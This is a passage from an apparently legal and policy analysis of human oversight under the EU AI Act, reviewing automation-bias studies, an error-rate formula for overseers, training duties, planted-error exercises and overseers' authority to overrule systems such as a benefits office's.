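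In a 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) that did not exist, inexperienced readers became much less likely to call the scan unremarkable, while very experienced readers did not change their ratings.

Experts appear to do better in these results than in the best-known earlier experiment. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy less among more experienced radiologists, but even the very experienced rated fewer than half of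 those mammograms correctly.

| Experiment and measure | Readers | Comparison condition | With wrong AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: correct ratings (comparison: correct advice) | Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| | Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| | Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: correct recommendations (comparison: correct advice) | Junior residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
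| | Advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Aneurysm study: scans rated unremarkable (comparison: no AI) | Inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| | Moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| | Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Wrong advice misled very experienced radiologists in 2023 but not advanced residents in 2026, probably because the residents had an easier task. They read written descriptions of the findings, so they did not have to find anything in an image. The wrong estimates were also off by 33 to 80 percentage points, and a resident who knows what the described findings mean can see that a low risk score does not fit them. The radiologists in the 2023 study had to judge the mammograms themselves, after ten correct suggestions in a row. If this explanation is right, expertise protects best where the overseer can check the output against something definite. It would therefore protect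 a caseworker who can recalculate an allowance better than one who has to judge a prediction of social exclusion.

Experienced specialists can also become less accurate after seeing AI advice. Liu reanalysed a dermatology experiment with 223 participants, who averaged 15.5 years of experience. They judged each case before and after seeing the AI's advice, so the comparison isolates the effect of the advice. Their accuracy fell from 51.0% to 43.9% on the five of 24 cases where the AI was wrong. In a similar experiment, the accuracy of non-experts judging art fell from 51.2% to 34.0%. The specialists' accuracy fell less, but Liu warns against reading much into the difference because both the tasks and the people differed.

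### Experts also reject good advice

The same two experiments show a disadvantage of expertise. When the AI was wrong, the dermatology participants kept a correct initial judgement 85% of the time, compared with 67% for the art novices. But when their initial judgement was wrong and the AI was right, they accepted the correction only 10% of the time, compared with 31% for the art novices.

Others have found the same tendency. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research in which experts under-relied on AI advice and novices over-relied on it. Experienced radiologists, for example, were more likely to ignore correct advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. In a 2025 study of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, examiners disregarded correct AI suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16%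 of cases (*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*). Non-experts more often used a correct suggestion to fix a wrong decision, while experts more often changed a right decision to a wrong one despite a correct suggestion.

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 novices recruited online. Both groups judged whether a tutor had praised a pupil effectively. A GPT-4 model suggested an answer, and the researchers arranged for it to be wrong 20% of the time. When participants saw only the suggested answer, tutors followed 66.0% of the wrong suggestions, against 75.5% for novices. But tutors also went wrong on 20.6% of the cases where the suggestion was right, against 13.4% for novices, and made more mistakes overall.

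This is a weak test of expertise, because the tutors were no better than the novices at the task without AI (69.6% and 71.4% correct). The tutors were also young, 22 on average, and all participants had first taken a short lesson on effective praise. But the study is a useful warning that people can have the relevant training and job title, and be more willing to disagree with the system, without being any better at the judgement they are making. A deployer that selects overseers for their domain expertise should check that they are good at the particular decision. That is harder in fields such as hiring, where people may dispute what the right decision was.

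### Explanations mostly change how much people trust the system

In a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, explaining an AI system's biased predictions to clinicians did not significantly improve their diagnoses. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that systematically biased predictions lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy to 61.7%, and that accuracy was 63.9% when the predictions came with explanations. An accompanying editorial, led by Rohan Khera of Yale University, said that time pressure would probably make such errors worse in practice.

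Later experiments help explain why the effect is so small. In Chen and colleagues' study, a written explanation made people reject fewer correct suggestions but accept more wrong ones. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four interfaces for an AI adviser that was right on 75% of trials. Participants correctly followed or overrode the advice on 61.8% of trials with the plainest interface and 66.9% with the richest. The improvement came from following the AI more often, not from getting better at telling right advice from wrong. Someone who accepted all the advice would have been correct on 75% of trials.

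The provider's explanations can still help when they give the overseer facts to check, rather than only making a proposal sound more plausible. For example, a caseworker who sees that the system used last year's income can check that fact.

### When an overseer lowers the error rate

An overseer removes some errors and adds others. Four quantities determine whether she does more good than harm:

- *e*, the system's error rate;
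- *s*, the share of its wrong outputs that she overrides;
- *r*, the share of those overrides in which she puts the right result in place of the wrong one;
- *f*, the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overrides.

The error rate that remains after oversight is

e(1 − s·r) + (1 − e)·f

The first part is the system's errors that she did not correct, and the second is the errors she introduced. Suppose the benefits system proposes 1,000 amounts and gets 50 wrong (e = 5%). The caseworkers override 30 of those 50 (s = 0.6) and enter the right amount in 24 (r = 0.8), which leaves 26 errors. If they also wrongly change 5% of the 950 correct proposals, they add 47.5 errors on average. The error rate then rises from 5% to 7.35%, even though they overrode most of the wrong proposals. If they wrongly change only 1% of the correct ones, the error rate falls to 3.55%. These numbers are invented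 for illustration.

Oversight lowers the error rate only if *f* is below e·s·r / (1 − e), which is about 2.5% in this example. The threshold is low because correct outputs far outnumber wrong ones, so wrongly changing even a small share of the correct ones can cancel out the benefit of catching many errors. An office that counts only the mistakes its caseworkers catch cannot tell whether oversight is lowering its error rate.

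The study by Chen and colleagues provides real values. There were only two possible answers, so every override of a wrong suggestion was right and *r* was 1.

| | Tutors | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions overridden (*s*) | 34.0% | 24.5% |
| Correct suggestions wrongly overridden (*f*) | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Highest *f* at which oversight would not raise the error rate | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| Error rate of the system alone | 20.0% | 20.0% |
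| Error rate after human decision | 29.7% | 25.8% |

Tutors caught more errors than novices and still ended up with a worse result. Both groups would have done better by accepting every suggestion.

The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but oversight under the AI Act is meant to reduce risk. A wrongful refusal that makes a family lose its home is far worse than an allowance that is €5 too high. If the errors that overseers correct do on average five times as much harm as the errors they introduce, the threshold for *f* is five times as high. An overseer can therefore increase the number of errors and still reduce the harm if she concentrates on the serious cases.

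### When the system is better than its overseer

The threshold falls as systems improve. With the same values for *s* and *r*, overseers may wrongly change up to 12% of correct outputs if the system errs in 20% of cases, but less than 0.5% if it errs in 1%. Keeping *s* up may also become harder, since a better system's remaining errors are likely to be harder to spot and overseers may lose skill by relying on it.

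Experiments from several fields fit this pattern. The meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results where people were better than the AI, and to worsen them where the AI was better. The average covers many kinds of task and interface, and most of the experiments were not designed to test legally assigned overseers.

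In a trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of 50 physicians, chosen at random, access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a later review, reports a median score of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In a newer logic experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, ChatGPT alone also did better than its users.

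An overseer who is less accurate than the system on average should therefore not override it every time she disagrees. She needs a specific reason, such as a recent job loss that the system's income figure does not reflect. A general feeling that the amount looks high is a much weaker reason. If caseworkers record their reasons, the office can later check which kinds were sound.

A good average record also does little to predict what happens when a system suddenly gets worse. Liu reanalysed an experiment in which 100 people made chess decisions with AI advice. For one group, the quality of the advice dropped from 80% to 20% after 20 of the 30 trials. These participants chose a good move about 70% of the time before the drop, 21% in the next five trials and 33% in the last five. Their first judgements, made before they saw the advice, did not get noticeably worse, but they had learned to follow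 the advice when it was good and were slow to stop.

In the formula, *e* had jumped while people's habits stayed the same. A benefits office faces the same danger when the tax authority changes its forms, because caseworkers who were right to accept nearly every proposal before the change may then accept far too many. Much of the value of overseeing a very accurate system may therefore lie in noticing when it stops being accurate, which requires someone to track its error rate.

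### Green's argument that people cannot do the job

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green draws a more radical conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people are unable to perform the oversight that such policies ask of them. Automation bias, for example, can persist after training. If so, requiring a human overseer creates a false sense of security that makes it easier for an agency to adopt a bad algorithm, without protecting anyone from it. The requirement also lets agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the harm. In the benefits office, the caseworker who signed a wrong refusal would take the blame for a system she could not realistically check.

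Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show empirical evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then review that justification democratically, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval. The benefits office would have to show, before using the system, that its caseworkers catch enough of the system's errors, rather than simply name them as overseers.

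Much of the newer evidence supports Green's doubts. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had professional qualifications, AI training and the freedom to ignore the system, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. But "unable" is too strong as a general claim. The advanced residents and the very experienced aneurysm readers still performed well when given wrong advice. Green also discusses a counterexample from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers who screened calls about possible child neglect were less likely to follow an algorithm's risk score when a technical fault had made it wrong. They had other information about the family to compare it with. This fits the better results for experts above, because people can catch errors when they know the field and have independent facts to check the output against.

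Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight fails easily, can introduce new errors, and may not be humanly possible in some settings. They share Green's worry about an illusion of control, in which people have the responsibility but not the means to prevent harm. They respond with their layered framework, in which oversight does not depend on one person catching every wrong output. But the framework is not evidence that layered oversight reduces harm. An organisation could also spread the work so widely that nobody is accountable, which is one of Green's fears.

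Another reply is to test whether each system's overseers can do the job. Langer and colleagues propose studies in which overseers monitor a system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs and override them correctly. Such studies are expensive, and their results may not carry over to another workplace or a new version of the system. Still, the proposal narrows the disagreement, because Green also wants evidence about the actual oversight arrangement.

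Green's proposal and the AI Act differ mainly over what should happen when there is no such evidence. Under Green's proposal, the agency may not use the algorithm until it has that evidence. The AI Act lets a deployer use a high-risk system if it meets its obligations, and Article 26(2) does not expressly require an experiment showing that its overseers are effective. A benefits office could therefore assign caseworkers who look competent on paper and discover only later that the caseworkers have been making the system's decisions worse.

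## Training overseers and keeping their skills up

Training is the obvious remedy when caseworkers are poor at catching a system's mistakes. Two articles of the AI Act deal with training, and a benefits office can comply with one while breaching the other. Article 4 concerns the AI literacy of everyone who operates or uses AI on the office's behalf, including a contractor who drafts letters with a chatbot. Article 26(2) concerns the few people who oversee a particular high-risk system.

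### Two duties to train

| | Article 4 until July 2026 | Article 4 now | Article 26(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Staff and others who work with AI for the organisation | The same people | Overseers of a high-risk system |
| What the organisation must do | Take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, "to their best extent" | Take measures to support the development of AI literacy | Assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence and training |
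| If someone takes a course and learns too little | Possible breach, if the organisation could have done more | No breach for that reason alone | The organisation must train her further or choose someone else |

The European Parliament and Council softened Article 4 because they thought a strict duty to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy would not suit every kind of organisation and would burden smaller businesses in particular. Organisations must still take account of what their staff already know, where they use the AI and whom it affects. A course for caseworkers who make decisions about homeless families should therefore differ from one for the press office. The Commission now has to publish practical examples, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board has to recommend common objectives.

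The relief covers only the general duty in Article 4, so overseers must still meet the same standard. Article 26(2) requires that the overseer actually have the necessary competence, training, authority and support, whereas Article 4 concerns the organisation's efforts. Suppose a caseworker finishes the course but still reads a score of 0.8 as a probability when it is a rank. Her office may well have complied with Article 4, but it cannot yet let her oversee the system.

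Article 26(2) requires a deployer to choose overseers who are already competent, and the legislators left it untouched when they rewrote Article 4. A deployer could still argue that the law can't demand a particular level of AI literacy from every overseer. Recital 91 describes an overseer's competence partly as "an adequate level of AI literacy", and if the legislators now accept that nobody can guarantee a level of AI literacy in any individual, they can hardly require one of every overseer. This argument is weak because a deployer can choose someone who has already learned without guaranteeing that a given employee will learn.

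Article 26(2) lists training separately from competence, so on a literal reading even a very able caseworker needs some training before she oversees the system, though the "necessary" training may take her only an afternoon.

### What the training should contain

Neither Article 4 nor Article 26(2) requires a certificate, and the Bundesnetzagentur points out that Article 4 does not require an AI officer either. Organisations can teach their staff themselves or send them elsewhere, and the German regulator suggests building up the content in three stages:

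1. A basic understanding of data and AI for the organisation, including the main technologies and their general risks.
2. More advanced knowledge of the AI the organisation uses: how it works, its particular risks, its legal class and the organisation's own role as provider or deployer.
3. Training for particular roles, with a technical, legal or ethical focus.

The scheme is non-binding and written for Article 4. Most of what an overseer needs belongs in the third stage, which the regulator describes in a single line. The Spanish agency, AESIA, goes further in its example of a smart insulin pump, where training and continuous evaluation must enable medical and technical staff to understand, use and supervise the system and to manage the health risks. Patients must also learn to use the pump.

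Doctors and technicians can share these aims and still need different lessons. For the benefits office, the five abilities in Article 14(4) suggest something like this:

| Topic | Caseworker | Analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and limits | Which applications the system can handle and which to decide by hand | Which data the provider used for training and testing, and which groups it barely covered |
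| Reading the output | What the score means and which income figure lies behind a proposal | How often applicants with a given score really do qualify |
| Known failures | Past files the system got wrong, such as irregular self-employed income | Error rates by group, and early signs of drift |
| Automation bias | Working out an amount before looking at the proposal | Spotting approvals that come too fast |
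| Overriding | Good grounds for changing an amount, and how to record them | Turning the recorded reasons into an error report for the provider |
| Stopping the system | Whom to call, and how to carry on by hand | When to pause it, how to do so safely and which records to keep |

The caseworker already knows benefits law, so most of her course is about the system. The analyst may need a course mostly about benefits law, and could learn a good deal from a week beside the caseworkers. Much of the course material should come from the provider's instructions for use. If the instructions don't mention any known failures, the office should ask the provider for them before it trains anyone.

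### Does it help to warn people about automation bias?

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that Article 14 is, to their knowledge, the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It names automation bias, but Article 14(4)(b) only requires the provider to enable overseers "to remain aware" of it. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a duty to notify, which a paragraph in the manual would satisfy. They argue that providers must take measures that make the bias less likely, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

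Under that reading, providers must do more than the wording of point (b) requires, though the reading fits the purpose of the article. It also leaves a gap, because providers control only some of the causes of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier list tiredness, workload, task difficulty, accountability for the outcome, the social environment and interface design. Many of these depend on the deployer. They therefore think it plausible that Article 26(2), read together with Article 14, obliges deployers to make overseers aware of automation bias as far as deployers control its causes. It is less clear whether the duty extends to measures that reduce the bias without raising awareness, such as a lighter caseload. Laux and Ruschemeier would like future technical standards to refer to the current state of research, so that the required measures can change with the evidence.

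The research so far gives little reason to count on warnings about over-reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), a research review, describes over-reliance as typically unintentional. Interfaces without friction can foster it, as can organisations that treat AI as an authority. Advice to rely less on the system is of little use to a caseworker who does not notice that she is relying on it.

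The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions in an annotation task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. If staff in an office have to fill in three extra screens to change an amount, removing two of those screens might therefore improve oversight more than a lecture on bias would.

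The training experiments described earlier suggest the same. Neither a tutorial nor a 20-hour course clearly protected people from wrong advice, while physicians did better when each recommendation came with a rating. The office should still give a general warning, since it takes almost no effort, but shouldn't rely on it.

Warnings about automation bias can also make overseers too quick to reject correct outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the Act names automation bias but not the opposite tendency, which may encourage providers to design systems that people reject too readily. They read this as a possible choice by the legislators to put human autonomy first and tolerate some human error. But if a suspicious caseworker mistakenly cuts a family's correct award, the family is harmed as much as if the system had made the error.

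### Practising on planted errors

Early experience with a system strongly shapes how people use it later, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This is an argument for showing caseworkers some of its mistakes before a long run of correct proposals has won their trust. AESIA recommends doing so through the test mode mentioned earlier, which it calls "forced error". In a benefits office it would work as follows:

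1. The provider builds a mode in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs. Staff can switch it on only in a test environment, since a planted error in the live system could become a real one.
2. The office fills the test environment with data and cases like those in real use.
3. Caseworkers go through the files, and should reject and correct the wrong proposals.
4. The office analyses the responses to see who trusted the system too much.

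In the insulin example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose for a patient with abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to reject it and enter the right one. The agency wants deployers to run the exercise before the system goes live and also as a training activity. This is only a recommendation, so a provider may sell a system without a mode for this exercise. In that case, an office could make its own version by pairing some closed files with altered proposals.

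A 2026 clinical review of AI in sepsis care, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, also recommends simulations with deliberately wrong advice. It combines them with a first assessment that the doctor makes before consulting the AI.

How the office scores the exercise matters a great deal. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) concludes from earlier research that a test must measure how well people catch errors together with how well they leave correct output alone. Suppose two caseworkers each check 40 proposals, eight of them wrong. The last column applies their results to 1,000 real files, assuming that the system gets 5% wrong and that every wrong proposal they reject ends up right:

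| | Planted errors caught (of 8) | Correct proposals wrongly changed (of 32) | Expected errors in 1,000 real files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker A | 7 | 10 | 303 |
| Caseworker B | 5 | 1 | 48 |
| No overseer | | | 50 |

An office that counted only the planted errors would put A in charge, and A would make six times as many mistakes as the system does alone. The invented figures also show how little a short exercise can measure. If B had wrongly changed one more correct proposal, her expected total would have been 78, which is worse than having no overseer.

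The exercise has other weaknesses. Caseworkers who know that someone has planted errors will probably look harder than usual, and they meet errors far more often than in real work. The office also needs to know the right answer to every file, which is possible when judging whether someone qualifies for an allowance but difficult when judging whether a decision is fair. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example in which a hiring system's provider expects it to select each group at no less than 80% of the rate of the most successful one. If the system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is only 75% of the men's, but the employer may still judge the selection fair. A trainer would have to settle what fairness requires before marking someone wrong for accepting that list.

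These are reasons to use the exercise mainly for teaching. A caseworker who has just approved a plainly wrong amount learns that she can trust the system too much, which a slide on automation bias would not have taught her. We don't know whether that lesson lasts, and AESIA offers no trial results. Using planted errors as proof of compliance raises further questions, which are best discussed with the other evidence a deployer can keep.

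### Why one course is not enough

Overseers must have the necessary training for as long as they oversee the system, but even a good course goes out of date. AESIA calls for particular attention to training whenever the provider releases a new version. A new version of the insulin pump could change the data, such as by adding illnesses or compounds, or the model, such as by adding a function that alters the timing of doses. In the benefits office, an update might fix the system's weakness with self-employed applicants but create a new one with students. Caseworkers trained on the old version would then keep focusing their checks on self-employed applicants instead of students.

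The context can change while the system stays the same, for example when a new law redefines income. The Bundesnetzagentur therefore recommends refresher training suited to the organisation's needs, regular evaluation, and a record of what each measure covered, how long it took and who attended. Neither agency nor the Act sets an interval for refreshers. A short refresher with each significant update or rule change makes more sense than an annual course, which may come eleven months after the change.

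A third reason to repeat training is that overseers may lose the skill they need to check the system. A caseworker who has not calculated an allowance by hand for two years may no longer notice a wrong one. Whether this happens, and how quickly, is an open question, and most of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy.

### What happened to doctors who used AI in colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor searches. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The team compared colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with those done without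 AI in the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the change.

The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without AI, they did so in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change.

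Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. But Poland also suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, thinks the heavier workload could explain the drop in detection. He also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose real skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou's 2025 review for the American College of Gastroenterology, adds that the study does not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel,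 which could greatly affect what they find.

Another reason for caution is that even with AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before they started using it. The difference was not statistically significant, but it would fit a general decline caused by workload or a different mix of patients. The largest drops were at the two centres with the highest initial rates, so some of the change may be a return to normal after an unusually good period. In a later reply to critics, members of the team called their work "hypothesis-generating".

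*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) then followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The team counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, as a stand-in for finding an adenoma, which takes a laboratory result to confirm.

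| Share of examinations with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian doctors' skill did not change significantly. AI helped the inexperienced ones only while they were using it. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. A loss of skill might therefore be temporary. Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegians never depended on the AI, since they found no more with it than without it. The trial could also have missed a small effect, because some of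 the inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase.

The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) reports that a three-year study at a single Japanese centre also found no decline in unaided detection. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas even improved. However, the research team included developers of the AI system, and in long studies doctors also improve through practice. A letter about the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that the doctors found more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer in examinations without AI. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. If so, a doctor's overall detection rate could remain steady while she pays less attention to the dangerous cases.

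So the Polish result is an early warning that later studies have not confirmed. It would be wrong to tell deployers that AI is bound to erode their overseers' skills, or to assume that long experience protects them. In a response to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that some loss of practice is acceptable, because people can focus on other parts of a task when a tool reliably takes over one part. They consider this unsafe only if the organisation fails to preserve the skills it needs when the tool is missing or wrong. They recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate checks of how well staff perform with and without it.

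A benefits office could check its caseworkers' skills cheaply by having each of them decide, say, ten closed files a quarter without seeing the AI system's proposals, then comparing their accuracy with their own results from the year before. If a caseworker's accuracy falls, they need practice in calculating allowances, and more teaching about AI would not help. Deciding files this way also keeps the office able to process applications by hand if someone has to stop the system.

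## Authority to overrule the system, and the support to use it

A caseworker who spots a wrong amount must also be able to change it. Article 26(2) requires overseers to have the "necessary" authority, and points (d) and (e) of Article 14(4) show that this has to cover setting aside an output, declining to use the system in a particular case, and stopping it. An overseer has this authority if she can do these things without risking punishment or waiting for permission that comes too late.

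### Formal power, technical access and practical freedom

A caseworker lacks formal power if the office's rules do not let her change an amount. She lacks technical access if the rules allow the change but the software accepts it only from a team leader's account. She lacks practical freedom if both allow it but, at every monthly meeting, her manager reads out the names of the staff with the most overrides.

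An office can check formal power by reading its own rules, and technical access by having someone try to change a file. Practical freedom is harder to check because it depends on what staff expect to happen to them. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, says people wrongly take operators' authority for granted. Operators may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right, whereas they can blame the system if they accept a wrong proposal. They may also feel unqualified to contradict it.

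How quickly an overseer must be able to act depends on what happens if she does nothing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares a required approval to a gate, which stays closed until someone opens it, and a power of veto to a switch, which stops a process that would otherwise continue. Suppose a caseworker in a benefits office has to wait two days for her team leader's consent. If every decision needs a signature before it leaves the office, the wait delays a family's money. If the system sends out its decisions overnight unless someone objects, the wait lets a wrongful refusal go out. The office could avoid this by letting caseworkers put any file on hold immediately and settling the amount afterwards.

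Not every overseer needs the power to stop the whole system, since a halt affects hundreds of applicants. The office can reserve that power for the analyst or a duty manager, as long as caseworkers can reach that person during working hours and he can act without waiting for a director's signature. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, goes further and recommends a formal way for operators to "stop the line", that is, to pause or halt the entire system without risk of reprisal when they suspect a systemic fault. It also suggests stating the power to override in the task description.

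The checklist recommends an escalation procedure, which can go up to senior management, for disagreements between two overseers or between an overseer and a system that reports high confidence in its output. An office should keep this procedure for hard cases. If every disagreement with the system goes to senior management, caseworkers can only ask for the system to be overruled.

An overseer with authority to overrule the system can still be criticized for her overrides. The office has to check overrides, because wrong ones harm applicants, and it may retrain or replace a caseworker whose overrides are mostly wrong. A caseworker loses the practical freedom to overrule the system only when overrides count against her even when they are justified.

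### What data protection law expects of a human reviewer

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that EU or national law authorises. An organisation can also avoid the rule by having a person make the final decision, so regulators and courts have had to work out when that person's involvement is real.

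The EU's data protection authorities say in guidelines revised in 2018 that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement, and that a "token gesture" is not enough. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document on putting the rule into practice, accordingly treats a decision that lacks meaningful human intervention as one based solely on automated processing. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025), a research paper, uses much the same test, defining human intervention by the reviewer's competence and authority to change the output.

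In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU applied Article 22 to SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The referring German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost every case.

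The judgment concerned two separate companies, so applying it within a single office would extend it. But the reasoning suggests that a benefits system's proposal could count as the decision if caseworkers sign nearly everything it produces. The Court did not set a percentage, and the rate of agreement alone cannot settle the question, because caseworkers should accept nearly every proposal from a very accurate system. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed it in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about whether the officers used their own judgement.

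In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's claim that its staff had reviewed decisions to deactivate the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud. The court found that Uber had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic. In its rulings on Uber and a competitor, Ola, it also treated several other processes as automated decisions, including assigning rides, setting prices and calculating fraud scores. A deployer that relies on human review should therefore expect to have to prove that the reviewers influenced the decisions.

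Article 22 of the GDPR is a useful guide to "authority" in Article 26(2) of the AI Act, but it covers less. It protects a person against a particular decision, whereas an overseer under the AI Act may also have to stop the whole system. Baum and Laux point out that lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a human to be a necessary part of the decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act calls for someone who can correct the process from outside. So a caseworker whose signature is required for each decision may satisfy the GDPR and still lack some of the authority she needs under the AI Act.

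An office that gives its caseworkers no power to change the system's result could breach both the AI Act and the GDPR. Its overseers would lack the authority the AI Act requires, and its decisions would be solely automated, which the GDPR allows only under certain exceptions.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a wider package on digital law. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the proposal would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a provision on when organisations may make them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that this moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026) shows that France, Poland and Romania were still commenting on a compromise text in March 2026, and the legislators do not appear to have adopted any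 change to Article 22 by early December. The Commission's text would keep the word "solely", so whether a reviewer has real power would still matter.

### Protection from dismissal

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, deals with companies that organise work through an app, such as ride-hailing and food delivery services. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Its Article 10 covers the people who oversee a platform's automated systems, and it is more explicit than the AI Act in several ways:

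| | AI Act, Article 26(2) | Platform Work Directive, Article 10 |
|---|---|---|
| What overseers must have | Competence, training, authority and support | Competence, training and authority |
| Power to override | Follows from reading it with Article 14(4) | Expressly part of their authority |
| Staffing | Only as part of "support" | Enough staff for effective oversight |
| Dismissal or other reprisals for doing the job | No rule | Prohibited |

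Equinet (2024), the network of European equality bodies, describes the last point as special protection from adverse treatment. Linklaters' *Platform Work Directive* describes it as protecting human reviewers from dismissal.

The AI Act's omission of a rule against reprisals looks deliberate, since the EU adopted both laws in 2024. The GDPR had also barred organisations for years from dismissing or penalising their data protection officers for doing their job. A court is therefore unlikely to read the same personal protection into the word "authority".

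Reprisals can still put the deployer in breach of Article 26(2). If the benefits office disciplines a caseworker for a justified override, her colleagues learn not to override the system, and the office no longer has overseers with the necessary authority. A regulator could act against the office, but it could not give the caseworker her job back under Article 26(2). She would need to rely on national employment law for that, which varies between countries.

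Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. This would cover a caseworker who reports that her office forbids overrides, but probably not one who loses her job for overriding a wrong proposal. A caseworker may therefore be safer reporting the problem than overriding wrong proposals, even though overriding them is part of her job.

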